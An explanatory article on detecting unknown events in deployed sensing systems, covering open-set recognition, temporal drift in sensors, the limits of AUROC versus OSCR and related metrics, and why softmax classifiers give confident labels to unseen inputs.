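# Detecting unknown events in deployed sensing systems: open-set recognition and AUROC under temporal drift

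## What is an unknown event to a sensing system, and what is temporal drift?

Many sensing devices use a classifier, which is software that turns measurements of the physical world into labels. A watch reports that its wearer is walking, a gas sensor names an odour, and a shore station identifies which ship sent a radio message. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples from a fixed list of categories. In use, the device also picks up unknown events, which are activities, odours or transmitters missing from the training data, and an ordinary classifier gives each of them a label from the list anyway. Open-set recognition is the branch of pattern recognition in which the system labels inputs from its training categories and rejects the rest. Sensors age, people wear them differently and rooms change, so even the known categories produce different data than they did during training.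 This change is called temporal drift, and it makes open-set recognition harder.

### From signal to forced label

Suppose developers train a wrist sensor on walking, sitting and cycling, and the wearer starts rowing. The sensor's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and its gyroscope measures the rate of rotation about the same axes. Software cuts this six-channel stream into short windows. *Hi-OSCAR* (McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues, 2025) describes an activity classifier for sensors on the forearm and lower back that uses ten-second windows, each overlapping the last by half, at 30 measurements a second. With those settings, one window of rowing from the wrist sensor is a table of 300 rows and six columns, or 1,800 numbers.

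A neural network condenses the table into a shorter list of numbers, called features, that helped to tell the training activities apart. Its last layer computes one score per activity from the features, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose the rowing window scores 2.5 for cycling, 0.5 for walking and 0 for sitting. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The device reports "cycling" with an apparent confidence of 82%. It has no output for "none of these", and the three numbers add up to one whatever the wearer was doing. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of kicking, which a closed-set classifier labels as cycling if the training data contain no kicking.

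### The open-set decision rule

A known class is a category with labelled examples in the training data. An unknown class, or unknown event, is a category that the system encounters in use but that had no labelled examples in training. Whether a class is known therefore depends on the particular system, so rowing is unknown to a watch trained without labelled examples of rowing, however often the wearer rows.

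Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, write the problem down compactly. Let K be the set of known classes. A closed-set classifier maps every input x to a member of K. An open-set classifier maps x either to a member of K or to one extra output, "unknown". It needs two ingredients: the closed-set probabilities p(k | x), one for each known class k, and a novelty score s(x), a number that is higher the less familiar the input looks. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

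- if s(x) > τ, flag x as unknown;
- otherwise, output the known class k with the largest p(k | x).

Closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class inputs that get the right label when rejection is not allowed, depends only on the class probabilities. Rejection depends on the novelty score, which Siwek and colleagues note can come from those same probabilities or from the geometry of the network's features. High closed-set accuracy does not guarantee good rejection, or vice versa.

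A false alarm occurs when the rule flags a known-class input, and the false-alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs that it flags. A detection occurs when the rule flags an unknown-class input, and the detection rate is the corresponding share of unknown-class inputs. An undetected unknown gets the label of a known class. Raising τ lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. If a device measures continuously in ten-second windows that overlap by half, a new window starts every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% then means about 36 false alarms per hour of familiar activity. These will tend to cluster because neighbouring windows share half their data.

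Developers usually set τ on a calibration set, which is known-class data kept out of training. If 95% of the calibration scores lie below τ, about 5% of later known-class inputs should score above it, provided those inputs resemble the calibration set. The training data are unsuitable for setting τ. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study that identifies ships by their radio transmitters, points out that a network has already fitted its training examples, so they score as more familiar than new examples from the same ships.

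Whether an event is unknown depends on its label, not its signal, which limits what any novelty score can do. McCarthy and colleagues observe that standing still and riding an elevator are different activities but physically almost identical. If "standing" is on the list of known classes and "elevator" is not, a motion sensor may record almost nothing that separates the two. (Their own devices also measured air pressure, which does change in an elevator.) The definition also covers only whether an input belongs to any known class. A listed ship that transmits under another listed ship's identity therefore passes the test, because its transmitter is known. To catch it, Abdul Razak and colleagues need a separate test that compares the transmission with the claimed ship alone.

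Researchers usually create unknowns for experiments by leaving one class out of training and bringing it back at test time, as McCarthy and colleagues did with activities from their set of nineteen. The alternative is to treat everything the annotators did not label as unknown. McCarthy and colleagues warn against relying on this, because people also walk and sit during unlabelled periods, and a system that correctly recognises this walking has that counted as an error.

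### Other sensors, same rule

The rule does not depend on the type of sensor, and much of the evidence comes from systems that have little in common with a watch.

Wi-Fi sensing needs no wearable. A radio signal reaches a receiver by many paths through a room, and a moving body alters them. The receiver already estimates how the room has changed the signal in each of many narrow frequency bands, so that it can undo the change and recover the message. This estimate is called channel state information. *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) used it to recognise twelve activities, including walking, clapping and lying down.

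An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors that each respond to many substances, so it can identify an odour only from the pattern across the array. Siwek and colleagues used fourteen sensor channels, divided each reading by its clean-air level, and trained classifiers to tell apart the vapours of root diseases growing on acorns.

In radio fingerprinting, a receiver learns to recognise individual transmitters by their manufacturing flaws, such as an oscillator that runs slightly off frequency or an amplifier that distorts the signal in a distinctive way. Each known class is a single transmitter. The method matters for ships because anyone can set the identity number in a ship's broadcasts, and the protocol does not authenticate it.

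Microphones can pick up signs of a fault in fans, gearboxes or valves. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes the current round of a research competition on detecting these faults. Because recordings of faults are scarce, entrants train their systems on normal sounds only. A system labels a sound "anomalous" if its score is above a threshold, and "normal" otherwise.

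### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

The microphone task uses the same score and threshold, but it is not open-set recognition because the system never has to identify which kind of normal sound it heard. Three research fields use nearly identical methods under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tries to organize the terminology, sorts them partly by whether the system should detect semantic shift, in which new classes appear, or covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the classes stay the same.

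| Task | What counts as positive | Must known classes be told apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | An input from an unknown class | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually the same; in some work, any input unlike the training data | Usually |
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a predefined normal, in class or in condition | No |

Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as essentially one problem, tested differently. Researchers in open-set recognition split one dataset by class, for example treating six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection treat a whole dataset as known and use other datasets as the unknowns. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes the two more sharply, with open-set recognition looking for new classes within the same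 domain and out-of-distribution detection looking for any outside data. By that distinction, rowing is an open-set problem for the watch, while the shaking of a watch left on a washing machine falls outside the domain.

To interpret a published detection result, a reader has to know which samples counted as positives. Cotti and colleagues report that their Wi-Fi system detected 82.5% of shifted samples while rejecting 5.2% of unshifted ones. The positives in that test were all known activities, recorded with a different receiver position, person, session or room. Under the open-set definition, every one of those detections would be a false alarm. AUROC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, also can't be interpreted without knowing what the positives were.

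### Temporal drift and its physical causes

Temporal drift is change over time in the data that known classes produce. In the notation above, the distribution of x for a given class k changes while the set K stays the same. If the wearer cycles more in summer, that is not drift, because each cycling window looks the same as before. Differences between sites are a closely related problem. In *DUPLE*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people climbing a wire mesh fence, barbed wire, a wall and a net, each fitted with vibration-sensing optical fibre. The signals differed between barriers in strength, frequency content and pulse shape, although the event was always climbing. Such a difference becomes temporal drift when it arises at an installation already in service, for instance when somebody replaces the fence.

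Some causes of temporal drift act at once. A watch's readings change as soon as its wearer moves it to the other wrist. Tang (2026) explains in *REFIT* that this move mirrors the sensor, so the accelerometer reverses sign on one axis and the gyroscope on the other two. A box-shaped sensor on a strap can also be put back on in any of 23 new orientations, each of which swaps some of the axes, reverses the sign of some, or does both. Tang calls the shift silent because the model keeps producing a prediction for every window. Machine sounds can change just as abruptly, even when the machine is healthy, as when a motor runs at a new speed. Nishida and colleagues list operating speed, load, heating temperature, microphone arrangement and background noise among the causes.

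Radio fingerprints can drift within minutes. A large part of the fingerprint is the frequency of the transmitter's oscillator, which depends on temperature and age (*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*, 2025). In *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) switched on twelve Bluetooth devices and recorded them as they warmed from about 30 °C to 56 °C, mostly in the first five minutes. They trained classifiers on the first three minutes and tested them on later minutes. Accuracy fell to roughly 40% for a classifier that received only the signal but stayed above 97% when the device's temperature was added as an input, which suggests that the cause was heat rather than elapsed time. All twelve devices used the same chip model, so the size of the drop may differ for other devices.

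Wi-Fi measurements in a home drift over days. *Less is More* (2026) describes a twelve-day deployment with a rule against major changes to the rooms. The data still reflected daily temperature swings in the electronics and building materials, small movements of furniture, and the growth of houseplants.

Gas sensors drift over months. The metal-oxide material in many electronic noses ages, and some substances poison it, so its response to the same odour gradually changes. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, call this first-order drift, and call the effects of uncontrolled conditions such as temperature and humidity second-order drift. The two are hard to separate, especially outside a laboratory. Even in their year of laboratory measurements, with humidified gas from a cylinder and a daily warm-up of about 90 minutes,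 the sensor chamber ranged from 38 to 43 °C and from 70% to 82% relative humidity.

Random splitting can also hide slow drift. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease from breath with an electronic nose, notes that such splits put samples taken close together in time into both the training and test sets, which makes performance look better than it will be in use. Its remedy is to train and test on data from different weeks and to keep all samples from one patient in the same set.

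### Known but drifted

New classes and changed conditions can occur separately or together, which gives four cases. For the watch they look like this:

| | Conditions as in training | Conditions drifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | Walking, watch on the usual wrist: output "walking" | Walking, watch on the other wrist: output "walking" |
| **Unknown class** | Rowing, watch on the usual wrist: flag as unknown | Rowing, watch on the other wrist: flag as unknown |

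*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with images, calls the two kinds of data in the right-hand column covariate-shifted in-distribution and covariate-shifted out-of-distribution data. The paper stresses that both kinds tend to appear at the same time, since a change in the weather alters the view of familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. Similarly, wearing a watch on the wrong wrist distorts the signals from both walking and rowing.

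Most of the difficulty comes from the top right cell. A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, and a drifted input also differs from the training data. Nobody can tell from a high score alone whether the wearer has taken up rowing or moved the watch. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) calls changes like this, which are irrelevant to the task, "nuisance novelty". Its example is a camera that somebody knocks over. The rotated picture is new to the system, but the people in it are doing familiar things, so the system should still output the name of the activity.

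Researchers disagree about whether drifted inputs from known classes should count as in-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, follows the usual convention and counts them as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues report the opposing view that covariate shift often lowers accuracy so much that a system should detect and reject the shifted inputs. They accept that this is reasonable in high-risk work such as medical imaging, and suggest a broader definition in which a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

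Once the twelve Bluetooth devices had warmed up, the temperature-blind classifier mislabelled about six in ten of their signals. A system that refused to label those signals would have prevented many false identifications, but an open-set test would count each refusal as a false alarm because all twelve devices were known classes. Unknown events and drift also need different responses. An unknown activity may require a new class and fresh labelled examples, whereas a watch on the wrong wrist only needs to be moved back to the other one.

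## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

At each threshold τ, an open-set system has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes these rates across all thresholds as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers report it in most studies of unknown events. AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but the operator of a sensing system needs to know more than that.

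### Building the curve by hand

Suppose a test contains four known-class windows with novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three unknown-class windows with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With τ at 0.9 the rule flags nothing, because no score exceeds it. Each step down then flags one more window:

| Threshold τ | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0/4 | 0/3 |
| 0.7 | 0/4 | 1/3 |
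| 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 2/4 | 3/3 |
| 0.1 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 0 | 4/4 | 3/3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Here its height is 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the second quarter and 1 over the second half. The area under the curve is 1/12 + 2/12 + 6/12 = 0.75.

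Counting pairs gives the same number. Let S⁺ be the novelty score of a randomly chosen unknown input and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen known one. In the form used by *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025),

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

On a finite test set, this is the share of unknown-known pairs in which the unknown input scores higher, counting each tie as half a pair. The three unknown windows and four known windows form 12 pairs. The unknown window at 0.3 outscores two known windows, the one at 0.6 outscores three and the one at 0.9 outscores all four, for 9 pairs out of 12, or 0.75. Counting pairs gives the same result as measuring the area under the staircase because the square around the staircase divides into 12 equal cells, one per pair, and the cells below the staircase are the pairs in which the unknown window scores higher.

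A score that perfectly separates known from unknown inputs has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means unknown inputs tend to score as more familiar than known ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or adding five to it, leaves AUROC unchanged, which is why Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) call it "calibration-free" in *Class Anchor Clustering*. This makes it useful for comparing methods whose scores have different scales. But AUROC can also stay the same when drift raises all the scores, even though a fixed threshold then produces many more false alarms.

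### The same calculation with bell curves

Suppose the novelty scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of unknown inputs follow N(2,1). The difference between a random unknown score and a random known score is then normal with mean 2 and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92,

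where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, the operator sets τ to 1.645. The detection rate is then 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2), or 64%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 therefore misses more than a third of unknown events at a false-alarm rate that many users would already find annoying.

The 0.92 and the 64% differ because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Half of that average comes from false-alarm rates above 50%, where the device would reject most of its wearer's ordinary activity. In this example, the detection rate at those settings is above 97%, which raises the average.

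AUROC doesn't determine the detection rate at 5% false alarms either. If the scores for unknown events were more tightly bunched, with mean 1.58 and standard deviation 0.5, AUROC would still be 0.92 but the detection rate would drop to 45%. With mean 3.16 and standard deviation 2, AUROC would again be 0.92, but the detection rate would be 78%.

Changing the threshold can't improve how well a score separates known from unknown events, but using a different score sometimes can. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the best possible score, which is the probability density of unknown data at each input divided by that of known data. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Developers normally can't compute it because they would need to know what the unknown events look like.

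### Rare events

Unknown events are usually rare. Suppose the detector above processes 10,000 windows, 50 of which contain an unknown activity. For a watch that starts a new window every five seconds, that is about 14 hours of data. At the 5% threshold, the detector catches about 32 of the 50. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 known windows, or about 500 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms are real.

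If half of the 10,000 windows were unknown, the same detector at the same threshold would produce about 3,190 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 93% of its alarms would be correct. AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. A stricter threshold gives only limited help when unknown windows are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator would still get about ten false alarms and seven correct ones, and would miss the other 43 unknown windows.

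Researchers value AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on the proportion of unknown inputs in the test set. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, makes it the main measure for this reason. Experimenters usually choose that proportion themselves, so a measure that depended on it would be hard to compare between studies. Researchers also don't have to choose a threshold to compute AUROC, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is in a particular application. An operator, however, works with one threshold and one mix of known and unknown events. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on monitoring arc welding, describes AUROC as threshold-independent but notes that the chosen threshold is critical in real applications.

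*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look overly optimistic when unknowns are rare and recommends the area under the precision-recall curve in such cases. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the detection rate. Precision depends on how common unknown events are, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports this area separately for each proportion of unknowns. A precision-recall area from a test set that is half unknown would be just as misleading for the watch as AUROC.

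The order in which events happen can also inflate AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* took simulated spacecraft landings in which nothing went wrong and labelled the later part of each run as if a disturbance had begun. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 on this data because its score depended on how far the run had progressed. When the benchmark matched disturbed and undisturbed data by time, the same detector averaged 0.54. Sensor drift poses a similar risk. If experimenters record all the unknown activities at the end of a session, a score that rises only because the sensor is warming up will appear to detect them.

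### The objection that AUROC ignores the labels

AUROC depends only on the novelty scores, so it would stay the same even if the system misclassified every walk as a bicycle ride. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set classification because it evaluates only the separation of known from unknown.

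AUROC doesn't measure how often a system identifies known inputs correctly. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) includes results on photographs of 50 known aircraft models and 50 unknown ones. A method called Hybrid has a higher AUROC than one called ARPL+ (0.843 against 0.814), but it names the known aircraft correctly only 73.5% of the time, against 91.5% for ARPL+.

The alternative that Bisgin and colleagues prefer is the open-set classification rate (OSCR), a curve that Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). For each threshold it combines two quantities:

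- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known-class inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly;
- the miss rate, which is the share of unknown-class inputs that the system accepts as known, or one minus the detection rate.

The OSCR curve plots the correct classification rate against the miss rate, which many papers call the "false positive rate" because they count known inputs as positives. When the threshold is high enough that the system accepts every input, the miss rate is 100% and the correct classification rate equals closed-set accuracy. A system therefore can't score well on OSCR by rejecting unknown inputs while mislabelling known ones.

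Many papers report the area under this curve. If one novelty score decides every rejection and there are no ties, the area is the probability that a random known input is labelled correctly and has a lower score than a random unknown input. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example mislabels the known window that scored 0.2. Three of the nine correctly ordered pairs contain that window and are excluded, so the area is 6/12 = 0.50. If the classifier mislabels the known window at 0.7 instead, only one pair is excluded, and the area is 8/12 = 0.67. Closed-set accuracy is 75% and AUROC is 0.75 in both cases. The second system is better because its mistake is on an input that a reasonable threshold would reject anyway.

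The area under the OSCR curve therefore provides information that accuracy and AUROC don't, even together. The aircraft results seem to show this too. MoEP-AE has lower accuracy than Cross-Entropy+ (89.4% vs. 91.7%) and very slightly lower AUROC (0.856 vs. 0.858), but a larger area under the OSCR curve (0.834 vs. 0.826). These differences are small, and Sun and Dong took the figures from different papers, so the order might change if the methods were rerun.

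Bisgin and colleagues tested their objection on a large collection of photographs. In the easiest of their three set-ups, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown ones were devices, vehicles and food. The table compares two ways of scoring novelty for the same kind of network. The first uses the highest raw class score, while the second, OpenMax, adjusts the class scores based on each image's distance from typical training examples.

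| | Highest raw score | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Closed-set accuracy | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Correct classification at 10% miss rate | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Correct classification at 1% miss rate | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| Correct classification at 0.1% miss rate | 21.1% | 36.2% |

AUROC favours the first method, but OpenMax is clearly better for anyone who can tolerate only a few misses. Bisgin and colleagues rightly present such reversals as evidence against AUROC. The reversals are weaker evidence that labels are the problem, since the two methods label known images about equally well. The reversal more likely comes from averaging over all thresholds, a fault that the area under the OSCR curve shares. Bisgin and colleagues reject that area too, partly because some methods give so many inputs the maximum confidence that no threshold can reach a low miss rate, which leaves those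 methods' curves incomplete. *GHOST* (2025) reports the area, with a warning that it has many of the same problems as AUROC.

Defenders of AUROC say that it leaves out the class labels by design. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses it to judge the detection of unknowns separately from classification, and notes that the area under OSCR can never exceed closed-set accuracy. A low OSCR area may mean that the system can't recognise unknowns or that it confuses its known classes, and these problems need different remedies. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters, reports both AUROC and OSCR so that readers can tell the two problems apart. *SmoothOperator* (2026), however, calls AUROC flawed for leaving out classification accuracy and uses OSCR instead.

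The defence is strongest when researchers compare several novelty scores on one trained network, because the labels are then the same for every score and leaving them out loses little. It is much weaker when they compare whole systems, as in the aircraft example. A paper that recommends a system for use should also report closed-set accuracy and OSCR.

### Measures closer to the operating point

Several measures avoid averaging over thresholds that nobody would use. Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average detection rate over the range. For the two bell curves, the average over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% is 0.59, compared with 0.92 over the whole range. *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023) applies the same idea to OSCR by showing only miss rates up to 10%, because applications such as face recognition need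 few misses. Which error to limit depends on the application. A watch that interrupts its wearer needs a low false-alarm rate, whereas misses may matter more at a port that checks the identity of ships.

A second common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The operator lowers the threshold until the system catches 95% of unknowns, then measures the share of known inputs it flags. In the bell-curve example, the threshold is 0.355 and the system flags 36% of known inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) and *What Information Matters?* both define the measure this way, and the second abbreviates it FPR95.

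Other papers use the same abbreviation for the reverse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold keeps 95% of known inputs. The two definitions both give 36% for the bell curves only because the curves have the same spread. If the unknown scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection would be 90%, while the miss rate with 95% of known inputs kept would be 43%. The direction can even change within one paper. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats unknown inputs as the positives for AUROC but sets the threshold for FPR@95 to keep 95% of known inputs.

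Results at a single threshold can look much worse than averages across thresholds. In one test in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), the method with the best AUROC and OSCR area accepted 90.67% of signals of unseen types when the threshold kept 95% of known ones. The paper's own method still accepted 70.89%. Dhamija and colleagues also found a steep fall when they tested a handwritten-digit network with Devanagari characters as unknowns. The ordinary network correctly classified 90% of digits at a miss rate of 10%, but only 8% at 1% and none at 0.1%. Their best method, trained with Latin letters as examples of what to reject, correctly classified 98%, 97% and 91% at the same miss rates.

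All of these figures hold only if somebody can find the right threshold. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* reports the miss rate at two thresholds. Its benchmark measure uses a threshold chosen from the test scores themselves to keep 90% of known signals. The other threshold comes from earlier validation data, as it would in deployment, and may no longer keep 90%.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse* goes further with operational open-set accuracy, which fixes the threshold on validation data and then measures how well the system balances correct classification against rejection of unknowns on the test data. *SmoothOperator* does not use this measure because choosing the threshold requires a substitute set of unknowns, often from a different dataset. It instead reports the correct classification rate at a 5% miss rate, which avoids the substitute set but again picks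 the threshold with knowledge of the test data.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on finding objects in images, points out that AUROC and FPR95 can't register an unknown object that the system never located, because the object has no score to compare with any threshold. Similarly, if a fence sensor scores only vibrations above a certain strength, an intruder who causes weaker ones wouldn't affect its AUROC.

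A score with a poor AUROC can still be useful. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, and the detectors' average AUROC was near chance. Yet for every detector in that comparison, withholding predictions for the highest-scoring inputs reduced the prediction error more, at the median, than withholding predictions at random. The scores helped identify inputs on which the model made large errors, even though they didn't reveal where those inputs came from.

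### Which classes play the unknown

The number of possible unknown activities is unlimited, but a test contains only a few, and the choice of which to include has a large effect on AUROC. Bisgin and colleagues tested one network, trained only on dogs, against two sets of other images. With the highest raw score as the measure of familiarity, AUROC was 0.97 when the unknowns were devices, vehicles and food, and 0.86 when they were other four-legged animals. Sun and Dong report a similar pattern for birds, with the best method in their comparison reaching an AUROC of 0.965 for unknown species that differ clearly from the known ones and 0.891 for more similar species.

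Researchers sometimes describe the difficulty of a test by its openness. With the same known classes in training and testing, the formula given by Miller and colleagues becomes

openness = 1 − √(2K / (2K + U)),

where K is the number of known classes and U the number of unknown ones. Six known digits and four unknown ones give 13.4%. The formula counts classes and takes no account of how similar they are, a limitation that Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Withholding one activity out of nineteen gives an openness of only 1.4%, but such a test can be very hard: when McCarthy and colleagues withheld running, their own method's AUROC was 0.295, well below chance.

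Rankings can change along with AUROC values. Koch and colleagues separate unknown classes that contributed background examples to training from those that are new at test time. They warn that including the first kind in an evaluation makes results too optimistic for applications that will mostly meet the second. For example, Bisgin and colleagues trained their dog network to give no confident answer on other four-legged animals. This raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.996 against new pictures of such animals, but from 0.969 to 0.979 against devices, vehicles and food, which played no part in training.

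A common remedy is to repeat the experiment with different classes withheld. Miller and colleagues average over five random splits of known and unknown classes. The average is fairer than a single split, but an operator also needs the individual results, because an average AUROC of 0.85 could hide one activity that the system almost never detects.

### Ten thousand windows are not ten thousand tests

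An AUROC from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. With 50 independent unknown windows, the AUROC of 0.92 in the bell-curve example would have a margin of error of about ±0.04, and adding more known windows would hardly reduce it.

Windows from a wearable sensor are not independent, however. Overlapping windows share measurements, and all windows from one person reflect that person's gait, build and way of wearing the device. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how this dependence affects comparisons of classification accuracy in two activity datasets. Raising the overlap from zero to 75% produced almost four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. At that overlap, confidence intervals that allowed for the dependence were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as ordinary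 ones.

The error is larger when the claim concerns new people. Shi and colleagues simulated two equally accurate classifiers on people who differed from one another. A standard test at the 5% level wrongly indicated a difference 72% of the time when it treated every window as independent, but 5.5% of the time when it used one result per person. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, found a comparable failure on real smartphone recordings of activities, where intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 38% of the time. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, provide corrected intervals for accuracy and similar measures, assuming that people are independent of one another even if each person's data are not.

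*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC curve* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) estimates intervals for AUROC using data from a blood test for a virus in pigs, with several samples from each animal. The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws samples at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and then computes AUROC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The clustered version draws whole animals instead and keeps all the samples from each one. For watch data, this means drawing people rather than individual time windows.

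Pang and colleagues compared the two on simulated data with six samples from each of 100 animals and a true AUROC of 0.911. They changed how much of the variation in test results came from lasting differences between animals. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value, should be 95%.

| Variation due to differences between animals | Ordinary bootstrap: width, coverage | Clustered bootstrap: width, coverage |
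|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.045, 94% | 0.045, 94% |
| 45% | 0.044, 82% | 0.065, 94% |
| 98% | 0.044, 63% | 0.094, 94% |

The ordinary interval stays equally narrow throughout because its calculation doesn't account for which samples come from the same animal. In this simulation, 60 of the animals supplied samples from both before and after infection, much as one wearer might supply both walking and rowing data. When each animal was either infected or healthy for the whole study, the ordinary interval's coverage fell further, to 55%, and accounting for clustering widened the interval from 0.045 to 0.110. Radio fingerprinting resembles this second case, since each transmitter is either known or unknown. On the real pig data, however, with 364 samples from 72 animals, accounting for clustering slightly narrowed the interval, from 0.042 to 0.041.

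Which unit to resample depends on the claim. To estimate performance on new wearers, a study should resample people, though Shi and colleagues caution that even the 22 people in one of their datasets are few for such methods. If the claim is about unknown activities in general, the unit is the activity, so a study that withholds three activities has a sample of three, however many windows each one supplies. Resampling people or windows can't show how well the detector would score on a fourth activity.

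## Why do classifiers answer confidently on activities they have never seen?

When a watch labels a window of rowing data "cycling" at 82%, the score only compares cycling with walking and sitting, the other activities on its list. It does not measure how well the data match cycling. Training tends to push such scores towards 100%, and in one common family of networks they can get arbitrarily close to 100% for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

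### How softmax shares out a fixed total

Researchers call the class scores that go into softmax logits. With three known classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, class 1 gets the probability

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

With three classes, walking, cycling and sitting, softmax turns logits of (2, 0, 0) into shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The shares must sum to 1, and there is no fourth share for "none of these". If a window of rowing data lowers the share for walking, the combined share of cycling and sitting therefore has to rise.

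Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output, so (2, 0, 0) and (−98, −100, −100) both give the first class a probability of 0.79. Very low logits for every class might indicate that the window matches none of them, but softmax removes that information. With three classes, the closest softmax can come to "none of these" is 0.33 for each, and a window in which the wearer is getting off a bicycle could produce the same output.

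Confidence depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying (2, 0, 0) by four gives (8, 0, 0) and raises the confidence in class 1 from 0.79 to 0.999, although the window and the ranking of the classes are unchanged. Larger weights in the last layer are enough to produce this increase, without any new evidence about what the wearer is doing.

Training encourages such increases. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If class 1 is correct, the loss is 0.24 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.0007 for (8, 0, 0). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that when a classifier labels a whole dataset correctly, scaling up all its logits always lowers the loss on that dataset. Developers often limit this growth by penalizing large weights. But ordinary training data contain no examples whose correct output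 is an even spread of probability, so the loss does not train the network to produce one for rowing.

### Far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed mathematically that better training on the known classes does not remove the problem. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants.

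Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a scale factor α > 0 and a known class k such that

p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε,

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. As α grows without limit, the highest confidence tends to 1.

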